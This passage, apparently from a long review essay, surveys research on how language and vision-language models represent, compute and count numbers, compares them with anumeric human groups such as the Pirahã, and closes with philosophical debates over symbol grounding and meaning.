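Circles may protect the models from small inaccuracies, because neighbouring numbers are 36° apart on the circle with period 10, compared with 3.6° on the circle with period 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of numbers. The fit was almost perfect, but adding along the line gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% of them right.

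GPT-J's mistakes differ greatly from those of a person who estimates. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 46% were exactly ten too low and 28% were exactly ten too high. A person estimating a total of 95 with the same coefficient of variation as Pirahã adults, 0.15, would be off by exactly ten in less than 5% of their wrong answers. GPT-J's errors were no more common in sums that required carrying, so failure to carry does not explain them. Instead, the parts of GPT-J that produce the answer tend to favour every number with the right last digit.

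The errors therefore reflect how people write numbers, much as mental abacus users' errors of exactly five reflect the beads they imagine. GPT-J's internal scale also jumps at 100, where numerals gain a third digit although the quantity increases by only one.

### Rough size and last digit

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related method in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the model estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives about 92. Another path works out the last digit, which must be 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together, these results give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

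The human approximate number system would be too coarse to serve as the first path. The rough answer has to fall within five of the true one, or combining it with the last digit will give the wrong number. With a coefficient of variation of 0.15, an estimate of 95 would be that close only about 27% of the time. When the rough path failed, the answer would usually be off by exactly ten, which is GPT-J's typical mistake.

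The path for last digits relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, which the model also uses when no sum is written out. For example, the entry for 6 and 9 becomes active when the model predicts the year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering began in 1960, since 1959 + 36 is 1995. When researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. So the model has not simply memorised the answer to each sum it has read.

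When asked how it added 36 and 59 to get 95, the model describes the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing it because text does not show what happens in people's heads.

### Keeping count of a line

The models in these studies start from numerals, which already specify the number. But in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku has to compute a quantity that isn't written in the text. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, so to predict the text, a model has to track how full the line is.

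Suppose a text has lines of at most 40 characters, and one of them begins "Four score and seven years ago our", which is 34 characters. Adding a space and the next word, "fathers", would make 42, so the line has to break before "fathers". The model receives tokens instead of characters, so to predict the break it has to add up the lengths of the tokens, work out the maximum width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues tested widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model usually broke the text in the right places.

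The researchers found ten components that track the number of characters in a line, each active over a certain range. One responds at about 35 to 55 characters, and the next at about 45 to 65. Together the components trace a twisting curve that looks like a helix from some angles. Changing the model's position on this curve made it break lines at different points, so the model does use the count.

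The ranges get wider as the character count rises, which Gurnee and colleagues compare to the way animals perceive number. This is the closest finding inside models to the human approximate number system, because it concerns how many items there are rather than what a numeral means. The model's count is also approximate. When the researchers tried to read it from an early stage of the model, they were typically off by about five characters.

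But unlike a person looking at a crowd of dots, the model reaches its count by adding up lengths it has learned for each token. It also combines several comparisons between the current count and the line width, each tuned to a different distance, to estimate precisely how much room is left.

### Do models have a human number line?

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) tested whether six language models represent numbers on a compressed scale, like the one on which the Mundurukú placed them. They used numbers close to powers of ten, such as 100 and 1,000, and measured how much the gaps between their representations grew. The gaps would all be equal on a logarithmic scale, whereas on an evenly spaced scale each would be ten times the one before.

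Along the direction in which a model's numbers varied most, each gap was 0.54 to 1.33 times the one before, which is close to logarithmic. Along the direction that best predicted the numbers themselves, this ratio ranged from 1.15 to about 15. Whether a model's scale seems compressed therefore depends heavily on how researchers look for it.

The researchers also tested random letter strings of the same lengths as the numerals. In one model, Pythia-2.8B, the strings showed the same compression as the numbers, although the pattern accounted for only half as much of the variation. Letters have no numerical size, so the compression may partly reflect length. Each power of ten adds one digit, so a model that encoded only a numeral's length would appear to have a logarithmic scale.

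*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) addressed this problem using numbers from 1 to 1,000. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a compressed scale fitted the distances between numbers much better than an evenly spaced one. The logarithm of a number explained 55–63% of the variation in these distances, while its digit count explained only 8–15%, so length is a small part of the explanation, at least in these models.

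Cacioli offers a different explanation, based on how often numbers appear in text. In a large sample of web text, the number 10 appears about a sixth as often as the number 1, and larger numbers are rarer still. A system that devotes more of its capacity to frequent inputs will compress the large numbers, even if it has never perceived a set of objects. The same may be true of brains. If so, people and models have similar scales because small numbers are more common for both, not because models have anything like a sense of quantity.

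The compressed scale also had little consistent effect on the models' answers. Cacioli asked them which of two expressions was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". Llama had a Weber fraction of 0.20, close to the Mundurukú's 0.17, but Mistral's answers did not follow the human pattern. Both models also had compressed scales for durations and distances, but performed at chance when comparing two durations or two distances. The scale was clearest in the models' later layers, but changing a number's position on it there affected the answers hardly more than a random change did.

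Even Llama's Weber fraction is only weakly similar to that of the Mundurukú. The Mundurukú compared sets of dots by eye, whereas adults who can count know that three dozen is more than twenty-eight. People take longer to compare digits that are close in value, but they rarely get the answer wrong.

### A distance effect without language

In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) found a human-looking pattern of errors in a model that had never trained on text. They trained it on sequences that each came from a new, randomly generated program. To predict how a sequence continued, the model had to work out the sequence's rules from the part it had already seen.

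The researchers then gave the model pairs of three-digit numerals, each marked to show which was larger. After 8,192 examples, it chose correctly 97% of the time when one number was half the other, but only 68% of the time when the ratio was 14 to 15. Its accuracy at judging whether the sum of two numbers was larger than a third number fell in a similar way, from 93% to 62%. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich liken this to the number sense of children who have not yet learned to calculate.

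A much simpler rule would produce almost the same scores on comparing numbers. Suppose the model compared only the first digits of the two numerals and guessed when they were the same. If one number is half the other and both have three digits, the first digits always differ, so the model would always be right. At a ratio of 14 to 15, the first digits differ in about 35% of pairs if all possible pairs are equally likely. The model would get these right and half of the rest, for a total of about 68%.

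The published scores cannot show whether the model relied on the first digit to compare numbers. A test could compare its accuracy on pairs such as 395 and 405 with that on pairs such as 405 and 415. A model that estimates would be about equally accurate on both, while one that relies on the first digit would get the first pair right and guess on the second.

The model learned to compare numerals from labelled examples after its initial training, so in either case the result is not evidence about what text teaches. It does show that a system with no experience of words or objects can make errors that depend on ratio, as people do when they estimate.

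### Counting past the end of training

Children who can count out a few objects eventually learn to count out any number in their count list, perhaps by bootstrapping. Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, tested whether small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can make a similar leap. They trained new models to read a row of a's and give a running count (1, 2, 3 and so on), rather than using models trained on ordinary text.

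No model saw a row of more than 50 a's during training, but the test used rows of up to 100. The models learned the numbers above 50 in one of three ways. Some also learned to recite the numbers to 100. Others counted from various starting points, so that a row of 30 a's might begin at 61 and end at 90. The rest learned to count up to 100 b's. The table shows results for models with four layers, and the ranges cover five ways of giving the model each item's position in the row.

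| How the model learned the larger numbers | Correct up to 50 | Correct from 51 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| By reciting them | 2–100% | 0% |
| By counting from different starting points | 100% | 46–99% |
| By counting b's | 100% | 69–100% |

Reciting the list did not help the models at all. They recited it perfectly, and most could count 50 a's, but none connected reciting with counting. Young children go through a similar stage, but these models had already seen the pattern hold 50 times. The most successful of the models that learned from different starting points also failed on rows four times as long as those in its training.

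Older recurrent networks succeeded at the same task with a single layer, so the transformers' difficulty was not due to a lack of training. A recurrent network reads one item at a time and updates a running state, so it can count one more item by repeating a step it has already learned. A transformer processes the whole row at once and can build on an earlier result only by passing it to the next layer. Its difficulty therefore comes from its design and is little evidence of how well number can be learned from text.

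Later models have gone further, but mostly on different tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps track of lines of up to 150 characters, but it had probably seen many such lines in training. The model trained on random programs learned to continue the list 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 99,999. By three-digit numbers, it could give the next number when no carrying was needed, but it didn't master steps such as 12,999 to 13,000 until it reached five-digit numbers. This is impressive for a model that had never seen a number list before, but it is still reciting, which did not help the models in Chang and Bisk.

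Current systems can also get around this problem by writing out their intermediate work, which, as Zeng and colleagues note, makes models much better at arithmetic and other tasks with many steps. A transformer that writes down a tally after each item can read it back and add one, much as a recurrent network does. The 2024 result therefore applies to small transformers working in a single pass and doesn't set a limit on what AI systems can count in 2026.

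### Can a model discover zero?

Zeng and colleagues trained models the size of GPT-2, an early language model, on 10,000 problems such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. The symbol 0 appeared only as the last digit of answers such as 10. The models then had to solve problems such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

None of the models learned to do this. Training on ordinary English first made no difference, and neither did two larger models with a billion parameters. In one run, when the correct answer was zero, the model's most common wrong answer was −1, and another 12% of its wrong answers were 1. It had located the answer approximately but did not produce 0 on its own. When 0 appeared in the question, the model mostly treated it as 3, 4 or 5, as though an unfamiliar digit had a middling value.

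The researchers repeated the experiment, leaving out each of the other digits in turn. The models did best when the missing digit was in the middle of the range and worst when it was 0, 1 or 9. When 5 was missing, they usually treated it as 6 or 4. In a version with only the digits 0 to 7, 7 became hard as well. The models seem to have been able to fill a gap between numbers they had learned but not to go beyond either end.

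The failure does not show that the models are worse than people at inventing numbers. The Indian mathematician Brahmagupta gave the first formal definition of zero as a number in 628, more than 2,400 years after the Babylonians developed their number system, which eventually used a symbol for zero to mark an empty place. The test is also partly about notation. A person who had seen 0 only at the end of numbers such as 10 could work out that 3 − 3 leaves nothing, but might not think to write the result as 0.

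Once the training problems included some with zero, the models learned quickly. With 64 examples, a model first trained on English solved more than 60% of the new problems, and with 1,024 it solved more than 90%. Models that had not trained on English needed about twice as many examples to do equally well. Zeng and colleagues take this as support for the idea that language helps learners acquire new concepts.

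However, the benefit may not have come from language itself. The researchers removed digits and mathematical symbols from the English text but turned most numerals into words, so the models could still learn from phrases such as "one hundred percent". Training on any structured material might also have helped, since a model trained only on random programs can later learn to compare and add numerals. To separate these possibilities, the researchers would need to train one model on text without number words and another on sequences that are not language.

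### Unfamiliar number systems

Languages build their number words in different ways. The word for 29 means "20 + 9" in French, "30 − 1" in Bengali and "2 × 12 + 5" in Birom, a language of Nigeria. None of these expressions contains a word for plus, minus or times, so a learner has to infer the operation. Linguistics competitions include puzzles in which secondary-school students have to do this with languages they have never studied.

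In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models*, Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) gave ten such puzzles to two models that reason before they answer, OpenAI's o1-mini and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. They replaced the number words with letters or made-up words so the models could not simply recognise them. The models often failed, but o1-mini solved nearly everything when the researchers added the familiar symbols, so that "A B" became "A + B". Unfamiliar symbols did not reliably help.

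The models could evidently do the arithmetic, but they had trouble recognising that two words side by side might stand for an addition or a multiplication. Naming the language a puzzle came from also helped o1-mini, even though the words were disguised, which suggests that it relied partly on memorised facts about real languages. Bhattacharya and colleagues concluded that models could not yet infer such rules from as few examples as people need.

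Newer models have largely overcome this difficulty. In *Last Words*, Li and Sproat (2026) invented six languages, so no model could have been trained on text about them. One language put the units before the tens, as in "four and twenty". In another, 1,000 was "one thousand" but 2,000 was "thousand two". Each model was given a few dozen numbers with their names and then had to name 500 others below a million.

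Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, did badly in at least half of the languages. Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, made no mistakes in four of them, and its apparent mistakes in the other two came from an error in the researchers' program. They had meant to make an exception only for "one", but the program applied it to every multiplier beginning with the digit 1, such as the 163 in 163,080. They had also left out some examples that might have revealed this rule. As with the looping number systems that Rips and colleagues imagined, the examples fitted more than one rule, and Opus chose the one that real languages are more likely to have.

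This task requires a model to connect numerals with words, not with quantities, so a model could do it perfectly without being able to tell how many spools are on a table. Opus 4.8's training also goes beyond predicting text, and the experiment cannot show which part of that training produced the result.

Li and Sproat point out that a child learns to name numbers from a single language, whereas Opus was presumably trained on trillions of tokens in many languages, including descriptions of how number systems work. But Opus needed only a few dozen examples for each new language. It would have used most of its earlier training text to learn what number systems are like in general, which a child learning only one does not need to know.

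## Can models count things they see?

The Pirahã paired balloons with spools without using number words. Language models start with the words, so the corresponding test is whether they can apply those words to sets of things. In a 2026 test, two models usually gave the exact number of dots in sets of up to about 150, far more than estimation can get exactly right. The same models miscounted the objects in about half of a set of photographs that each showed 8 to 80 objects. Other models often answer that a dog has four legs when the picture clearly shows five. Such errors may come from how a model processes images or from expectations learned in training, so they don't necessarily show that it lacks a concept of exact number.

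### From a picture to tokens

A vision-language model combines a language model with an image encoder, a network that divides a picture into a grid of small squares. The encoder converts each square into a token, a list of numbers that the language model processes alongside the words of the question. If the squares are 32 pixels wide, a picture of 480 by 480 pixels becomes 15 × 15 = 225 tokens, however many objects it shows.

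The grid's lines don't follow the edges of objects. One large duck may cover twenty tokens, while several small ones may share a single token. To count the ducks, the model has to identify which tokens belong to the same duck and which contain more than one.

*ResVision* (2026) measured both problems. When three objects in a row covered two tokens, the boundary cut the middle object in half and made it 57% less distinct from its neighbours. In another test, between 6 and 20 objects shared ten tokens. The language model was right at least 93% of the time when there were fewer objects than tokens, and never when there were more. A simple classifier that read the tokens directly got every count right, so the encoder had preserved the information but the language model failed to use it. However, the classifier may have estimated the number from how tightly the objects were packed, which would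 be easier than separating them.

### A sense of quantity without words

Networks can become sensitive to quantity without learning any words. *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines* (2019) describes networks that learned only to model the images they received. When these networks compared sets, the number of items influenced their answers more than any other feature. Number also shaped their internal representations before they had to make decisions about it. Features that usually vary with number, such as the area the items cover, also affected the networks, as they do people.

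In 2019 the neuroscientist Andreas Nieder and two colleagues reported that units tuned to particular numbers, or "number neurons", emerge in a network trained only to recognise objects. Zhang and Wu (2020) replied in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* that the analysis used too few images for such a large network, and that it would find number neurons even in an untrained network with random connections. For example, a test that wrongly picks out 1% of units will find 500 number neurons in a network of 50,000 units that has none.

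This criticism concerns single units, so it applies less to the evidence from networks that compared whole sets. None of this work suggests that networks can learn exact numbers from images alone. Even the networks that Zhang and Wu trained specifically on number had trouble with unfamiliar kinds of image, especially for larger sets.

### Naming and drawing up to ten objects

In *Visual Enumeration is Challenging for Large-scale Generative AI*, Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2024) asked four models how many apples, people, butterflies, dots or clip-art objects a picture contained. They used 50 pictures for each kind of object and each number from one to ten. Two older models, ViLT and BLIP-2, got fewer than 30% right and sometimes failed with one or two objects. GPT-4V got 73.9% right and Gemini 70.6%, often with no mistakes on pictures of up to four objects.

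GPT-4V and Gemini met the standards researchers use to judge whether children understand numbers, but only up to six. Children do not go through this stage. The models had apparently improved one number at a time.

Testolin and colleagues also reversed the task and asked image generators to draw a specific number of objects, in a version of the Give-N task. The best, DALL-E 3, drew the right number 47.7% of the time. Its predecessor, DALL-E 2, occasionally drew the wrong number of dots but arranged them in the shape of the numeral, such as an 8. It had linked the number more firmly to the numeral than to a quantity.

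To find out whether the errors resembled human estimation, the researchers fitted a line to the logarithms of the spread and the mean of each model's answers:

log(spread) = α + β × log(mean)

Estimation gives a slope β of 1, which means a constant coefficient of variation, while independent slips in counting would give 0.5. GPT-4V's slope was close to 1 for people, butterflies and clip art, but 0.73 for dots. Gemini's errors followed no consistent pattern for most kinds of object. DALL-E 3 came closest to human estimation, with slopes near 1 for everything it drew. These slopes are rough because each line was fitted to at most ten set sizes, but a general sense of number should not depend so much on the kind of object.

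### Exact answers beyond a hundred

*Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on black dots and photographs. It defined a model's range as the largest set size up to which the model gave the exact number at least 80% of the time. The table shows six of the models, which had to answer with only a number.

| Model | Range for dots | Photographs of 8–80 objects, correct | Photographs of 2–10 objects, correct |
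|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 52% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 51% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 24% | 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 12% | 67% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 14% | 59% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 22% | 74% |

Some of the ranges are uncertain. Claude Sonnet 5's, for example, could be from 6 to 50. But small sets were clearly easier, and all nine models did well with up to three or four dots. *Counting Circuits* (2026) reports a possible counterpart inside models, where small counts form separate clusters and larger ones crowd together. The researchers liken this to the way people handle small and large sets differently. However, they saw the clusters on a two-dimensional map made with a technique that can distort distances.

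Beyond its range, each model usually gave too low a number, unlike the Pirahã in Gordon's experiments, whose estimates were almost exactly right on average. Within their range, the two best Gemini models cannot have been estimating as people do. Someone with a coefficient of variation of 0.15 who was shown 150 dots would give the exact number only about 2% of the time. To be right 80% of the time, they would need a coefficient below 0.003.

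Gemini 3.7 Flash probably reasoned its way to its answers, because the instruction to give "a number alone" applied only to its visible reply. It typically used about 480 tokens of hidden reasoning per answer, and more than 3,000 for 150 dots. When Jia and colleagues asked it to reason openly instead, its range fell to 80. In six of its 30 open replies about sets of 80 or more, it tallied the dots row by row and was always right. In the other 24, it estimated the number of dots in each region and added the estimates, which gave the exact total only eight times.

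Photographs were harder for every model. Even the best model got about 20% right when a photograph showed 61 to 80 objects. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) had found that earlier models also counted poorly when a picture contained several kinds of object.

### Giving a model a finger

Jia and colleagues gave the models an aid similar to the way a child touches each cracker while counting. A model could choose a point in the picture, and a program drew a numbered tag there and returned the marked picture. The program did not detect objects, so the model had to find them all itself.

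The tags helped few models. On dots, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved from 36% to 50%, but GPT-5 mini fell from 48% to 18%. The difference seems to depend on how accurately a model can point. In a picture 1,000 pixels high, GPT-5 mini's tags would typically land 40 pixels from their objects, compared with less than two pixels for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Tagging every object once is a form of one-to-one matching. For every 100 objects in crowded photographs, Flash-Lite missed 38 and tagged about four twice. The Pirahã in Xagiopai had a much easier set to match, a row of ten spools, but the contrast is still interesting because Flash-Lite had the number words and failed to tag each object once.

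The researchers also checked whether the models used the tags to count or just drew enough of them to match a number they had already chosen. After a model placed its tags, the program secretly removed one. Gemini 3.7 Flash replaced it in 84% of trials, so it was evidently checking tags against dots. Flash-Lite was less reliable. The order of tagging makes no difference to someone who counts correctly, but Flash-Lite reached the same total only 44% of the time when it had to tag the same dots in the opposite order, compared with 65% when it repeated the original order.

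### A puma with five legs

A model can answer "four" when asked how many legs a puma in a picture has without counting them, because it has learned the usual number from text and other pictures. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, therefore altered pictures of familiar things so that the usual answer was wrong. They gave 68 mammals a fifth leg and 23 birds a third leg, and changed the number of stripes on shoes, stars on flags and pieces on chessboards. People checked the pictures and discarded unclear ones.

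The five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, they averaged 17.05% overall and only 2.12% on animals' legs. The overall average overstates how well they counted, because one of the seven topics was optical illusions, where they scored about 50% on yes-or-no questions, no better than guessing. They averaged about 11% on the six counting topics.

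Poor counting alone cannot explain these scores, since the models gave the expected wrong answer about 76% of the time across all topics. Removing or changing the background made the subjects less familiar and raised the models' accuracy to 38%. Adding a name such as "Adidas" to the picture lowered accuracy by two to six points. People with limited time scored between about 45% and 96%, so some pictures were hard for them too.

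*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is a cleaner test, with 554 pairs of pictures, mostly with small counts. Each pair has an ordinary picture and an altered one, in which a giraffe might have five heads or a car six wheels. Sixteen models chose from four possible answers. They averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, and in 77% of their errors on the altered pictures they chose the usual number. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on the ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones.

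People scored 97.5% on the altered pictures, but this overstates how well one person would do because it counts the majority answer of 25 people. If each person were right 80% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would almost never be wrong. The models' average was higher than in 2025, but this is weak evidence of progress because the questions were multiple-choice and many of the changes were larger than one extra leg. The models did worse when a part was missing than when one was added. When a part was missing, they gave the usual number about two-thirds of the time.

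### Reasoning, cropping and code

Reasoning and warnings improved accuracy only slightly. Alzahrani and colleagues turned reasoning off for their main test. Turning it on for four of the models raised accuracy on altered pictures by 3.8 points. Warning models that some pictures had unrealistic counts added 4.3 points. Vo and colleagues found that showing models examples of altered animals did not help, but *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), which draws on the same animal pictures, reports that examples can help.

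OpenAI's o4-mini could crop and enlarge pictures with code, but this raised its score in the 2025 test only from 23% to 25%. It used the tools on fewer than a third of the questions. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models ready-made crops and enlargements of the altered part, so the results did not depend on whether a model chose to use tools. Across five kinds of question, crops raised GPT-5's accuracy by 4.5 points and enlargements raised Claude Sonnet 4's by 11.8. On counting questions, however, enlargements lowered the models' average accuracy by 3.1 points. The questions also stated the usual answer before asking what was there, which made the test harsher than ordinary use.

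Newer models use tools more readily. In *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), Rohan Doshi of Google describes how the model writes code to draw a numbered box around each finger on a hand before giving the total. Google reports gains of 5–10% on most vision benchmarks but no separate figure for counting. In *Testing Gemini 3 Pro*, Batra (2025) found that the Pro model correctly counted six legs on a cat, two stripes on a shoe and seven stripes on an American flag. But these were crude computer drawings, and the cat drawing included the words "Count carefully!"

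Alzahrani's team tested smaller or cheaper models with reasoning off, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's results on dots show how much a model can gain by reasoning through a picture. It is therefore uncertain how well the strongest systems of late 2026 would do on the photographic tests.

### Is the problem vision or number?

*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three stages at which counting can fail: recognising the objects, representing how many there are, and putting the number into words. A wrong answer alone does not show which stage failed.

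When models are shown altered animals, the encoded picture often seems to contain enough information to count the legs. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of image encoders, and it got 95% of the leg counts right. Alzahrani and colleagues found that two models drew more on the tokens showing the relevant parts when they answered correctly, one by 35% and the other by 20%. Artificially strengthening this reliance in 14 models raised their accuracy by a small amount, 3.3 points on average, without adding anything to the picture. A model that misses a fifth leg may have overlooked it, which would not show that the model cannot count.

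Crowded photographs are difficult for a different reason. Gemini 3.7 Flash counted correctly for every set of dots in a sample that went up to 60, but for only 52% of photographs with 8 to 80 objects. Most of those photographs also had 60 objects or fewer, so the model probably had trouble finding the objects.

Success at counting is easier to interpret when the model itself, rather than a separate program, picks out the objects. Gemini 3.7 Flash's results with dots show that it can apply number words exactly to sets it has not seen before. But its training included images, and some developers train models specifically to point at objects and count them, so the results leave open whether it could have learned this from text alone.

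## Do these findings show whether language models understand?

Studies of anumeric peoples cannot show whether a language model understands number. These people can see, handle and share things but have no words for exact quantities, while a text-only model has the words but no such experience. The studies can still show which number abilities people can have without having others, and therefore which abilities researchers should test separately in models.

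Text is also a better source for some concepts than for others. Much of what there is to know about seven is how it relates to other numbers, and people write those relations down. The smell of a rose is much harder to describe in writing.

### An argument from the Pirahã to language models

Someone could argue from the human evidence that models understand number. Adults without number words cannot keep exactly seven things in mind, and adults who have learned to count can, so people get the concept of large exact numbers from language. Language models learn from text that contains the same number words and many examples of their use. They therefore have the source from which people get the concept, and may hold it in much the same way.

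This argument would counter the common objection that language models cannot understand because they have no bodies or senses. The Pirahã have both, but bodies and senses alone have not given them a way to remember exactly seven spools.

Lupyan and two co-authors come close to this view. They cite the Nicaraguan homesigners as evidence that people struggle with exact number when they lack the words, even in a numerate culture. They also argue that any sufficiently powerful learner, biological or artificial, acquires ready-made abstractions from language. But they do not argue from a culture without number words, and they conclude more broadly that such a learner ends up with a compressed model of the world.

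Rothschild reasons in the opposite direction, from models to people. He calls language models a "possibility proof" that exposure to large amounts of text can by itself produce significant cognitive abilities, which makes it more plausible that language does something similar for humans. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) use the Pirahã to argue that AI systems should use language to communicate but not as their internal representation. They treat number words as a technology for storing quantities.

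The claim that people owe large exact numbers to language may also be too specific. Pal (2026), in *The Pirahã and the cognitive gap in Frege's theorem*, argues that people need some stable, reusable marker, which could be a spoken numeral, a scratch on a stick or a knot in a cord. Pal starts from a principle that the philosopher Gottlob Frege used to derive arithmetic:

#F = #G if and only if the Fs and the Gs pair off one to one

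If F stands for the spools on a table and G for the balloons, the right-hand side means that each spool has its own balloon. The left-hand side means that the number of spools, #F, is the same as the number of balloons, #G. Pirahã adults can pair spools with balloons, at least in some conditions, but on Pal's account they have no equivalent of the # sign, which turns a pairing on the table into a number that someone can name and still use when the spools are gone.

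According to Pal, people's grasp of exact numbers depends on a whole practice of counting or tallying, and number words support it only as part of such a practice. If so, a model that has acquired the words may still lack the practice. However, Pal makes no claim about what causes people to acquire this grasp of numbers, so the account cannot show that a model would need to acquire it in the same way.

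### Why the words might not be enough

Even if people need number words to learn number concepts, the words may not be sufficient, and what a learner gets from them evidently depends on the learner. The Mundurukú have words up to five but rarely count with them, and many three-year-olds recite to ten without knowing what most of the words mean. Pal mentions a more extreme case, a chimpanzee named Ai who learned to use numerals through years of training with symbols, objects and patient teachers. She learned the numerals one at a time, and her learning never sped up as children's does once they understand counting.

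The design of the human studies also limits what they can show about learning from words alone. The 30 Tsimane' adults who matched pebbles could count to very different numbers, but all of them could see the pebbles, move them and keep track of three or four at once, and all had spent their lives handling food and tools. The comparison therefore tests what number words add to this experience, and it reveals little about what the words could teach a learner without it.

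Carey argues that children work out the rest of the count list from small sets they can see. If so, a learner without access to such sets would have to work it out in some other way.

Models have far more language to learn from than people do. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that a person takes in 30 million to 400 million words by the age of 20, which is three to five orders of magnitude less than a large language model's training text. A model might learn from that much text what no person could learn from words alone. This difference makes it harder to predict from human learning what models can or can't learn, because a child's failure to learn number from a few thousand recitations is weak evidence about what a model can learn from trillions of words.

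### Another path to the same structure

Besides number words, text contains descriptions of the counting routine, such as advice to parents on teaching a child to touch each object once, and computer programs that count. A model could learn the routine from these and apply it to anything someone describes in words. It might also develop its own equivalent method, as some models have done for addition.

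Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, explain why text might reveal so much. People's concepts shape what they write, so a learner can infer the concepts from the writing, much as physicists can infer a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to the finding that a record of one changing quantity in a physical system is sometimes enough to reconstruct the others. For example, someone who has only a record of a pendulum's positions can work out its speeds.

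The comparison with a pendulum makes it plausible that text carries information about unwritten thoughts, but it cannot show how much. A pendulum follows a fixed law and the record of its motion has no gaps, whereas writers leave out much of what their readers can see or already know, such as the colour of polar bears. Piantadosi and Hill conclude only that it is hard to tell by intuition what a learner could infer from text.

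Their other example is AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It had never been given a zinc ion, yet it often correctly arranged the parts of a protein around the place where one belongs. This shows that a network can infer the effects of something absent from its data. It is less clear that AlphaFold has a concept of zinc, or that a model that gets sums right has a concept of number.

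### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary can look up any word, but each definition leads only to more Chinese words. Harnad argued that some symbols must connect directly to sensory experience, or none of them will mean anything to the learner. In *Language writ large*, a more recent article written as a dialogue with ChatGPT, he maintains that language models completely lack this connection. He suggests that some of their apparent depth comes from constraints in human language at a very large scale.

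The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument in 2020 with a story about an octopus that eavesdrops on a conversation between two people on land and learns to use their words correctly. What it has learned won't help it work out which object is a coconut, because it knows only which words go with "coconut". Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning.

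Piantadosi and Hill agree that the octopus could not find the coconut but deny that meaning depends on finding it. They point out that people understand "postage stamp" without knowing everything that could be one. If a country issued stamps made of glass, or stamps that existed only online, people would still recognise them as stamps because they are bought to have letters delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning comes mostly from its relations to other concepts, in this case payment, letters and delivery. What a word refers to is an optional part of its role and matters more for "coconut" than for "justice".

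*Meaning without reference* argues that models have some of the relations that make up human meaning, but does not claim that they have everything people have. It argues that further experience would enrich these relations, much as chemistry enriched the concept of water. The word "water" already had meaning before people discovered that water is H₂O.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) replies that the relations between human concepts already depend on perception, action and people's commitments to one another. On this view, text has meaning before a model processes it, and models get around the grounding problem by using meaning that people have supplied. This plausibly explains where a model's meanings come from, but relying on meaning supplied by others does not by itself show a lack of understanding. Most people also get their concept of a quark from what others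 have written, and few would conclude that the word means nothing to them.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related reply by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it because their community has a history of using the name. The words of models trained on that community's writing may refer to things in the same way. This is a good answer to the claim that a model's words refer to nothing, but it does not show that the model understands them. A three-year-old who recites "seven" is using a word that refers to seven in her community, even if she cannot yet hand over seven blocks when asked.

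Other philosophers think models need no inheritance of this kind. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that representations learned from text and from images share much of their structure. It suggests that grounding requires only the right patterns of co-occurrence, caused in the right way. If this is correct, Harnad's dictionary is misleading because it is too small, and a learner could work out how words fit the world from the relations among enough of them. However, much of the argument depends on what counts as "caused in the right way", and critics can reply that only contact with things does.

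Part of the disagreement comes from using the word "grounding" for several things. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) credits the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière with distinguishing referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic grounding. A text-only model lacks the sensorimotor kind that Harnad requires, but could still have the relational kind that Piantadosi and Hill describe. Researchers disagree about which kind understanding requires. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

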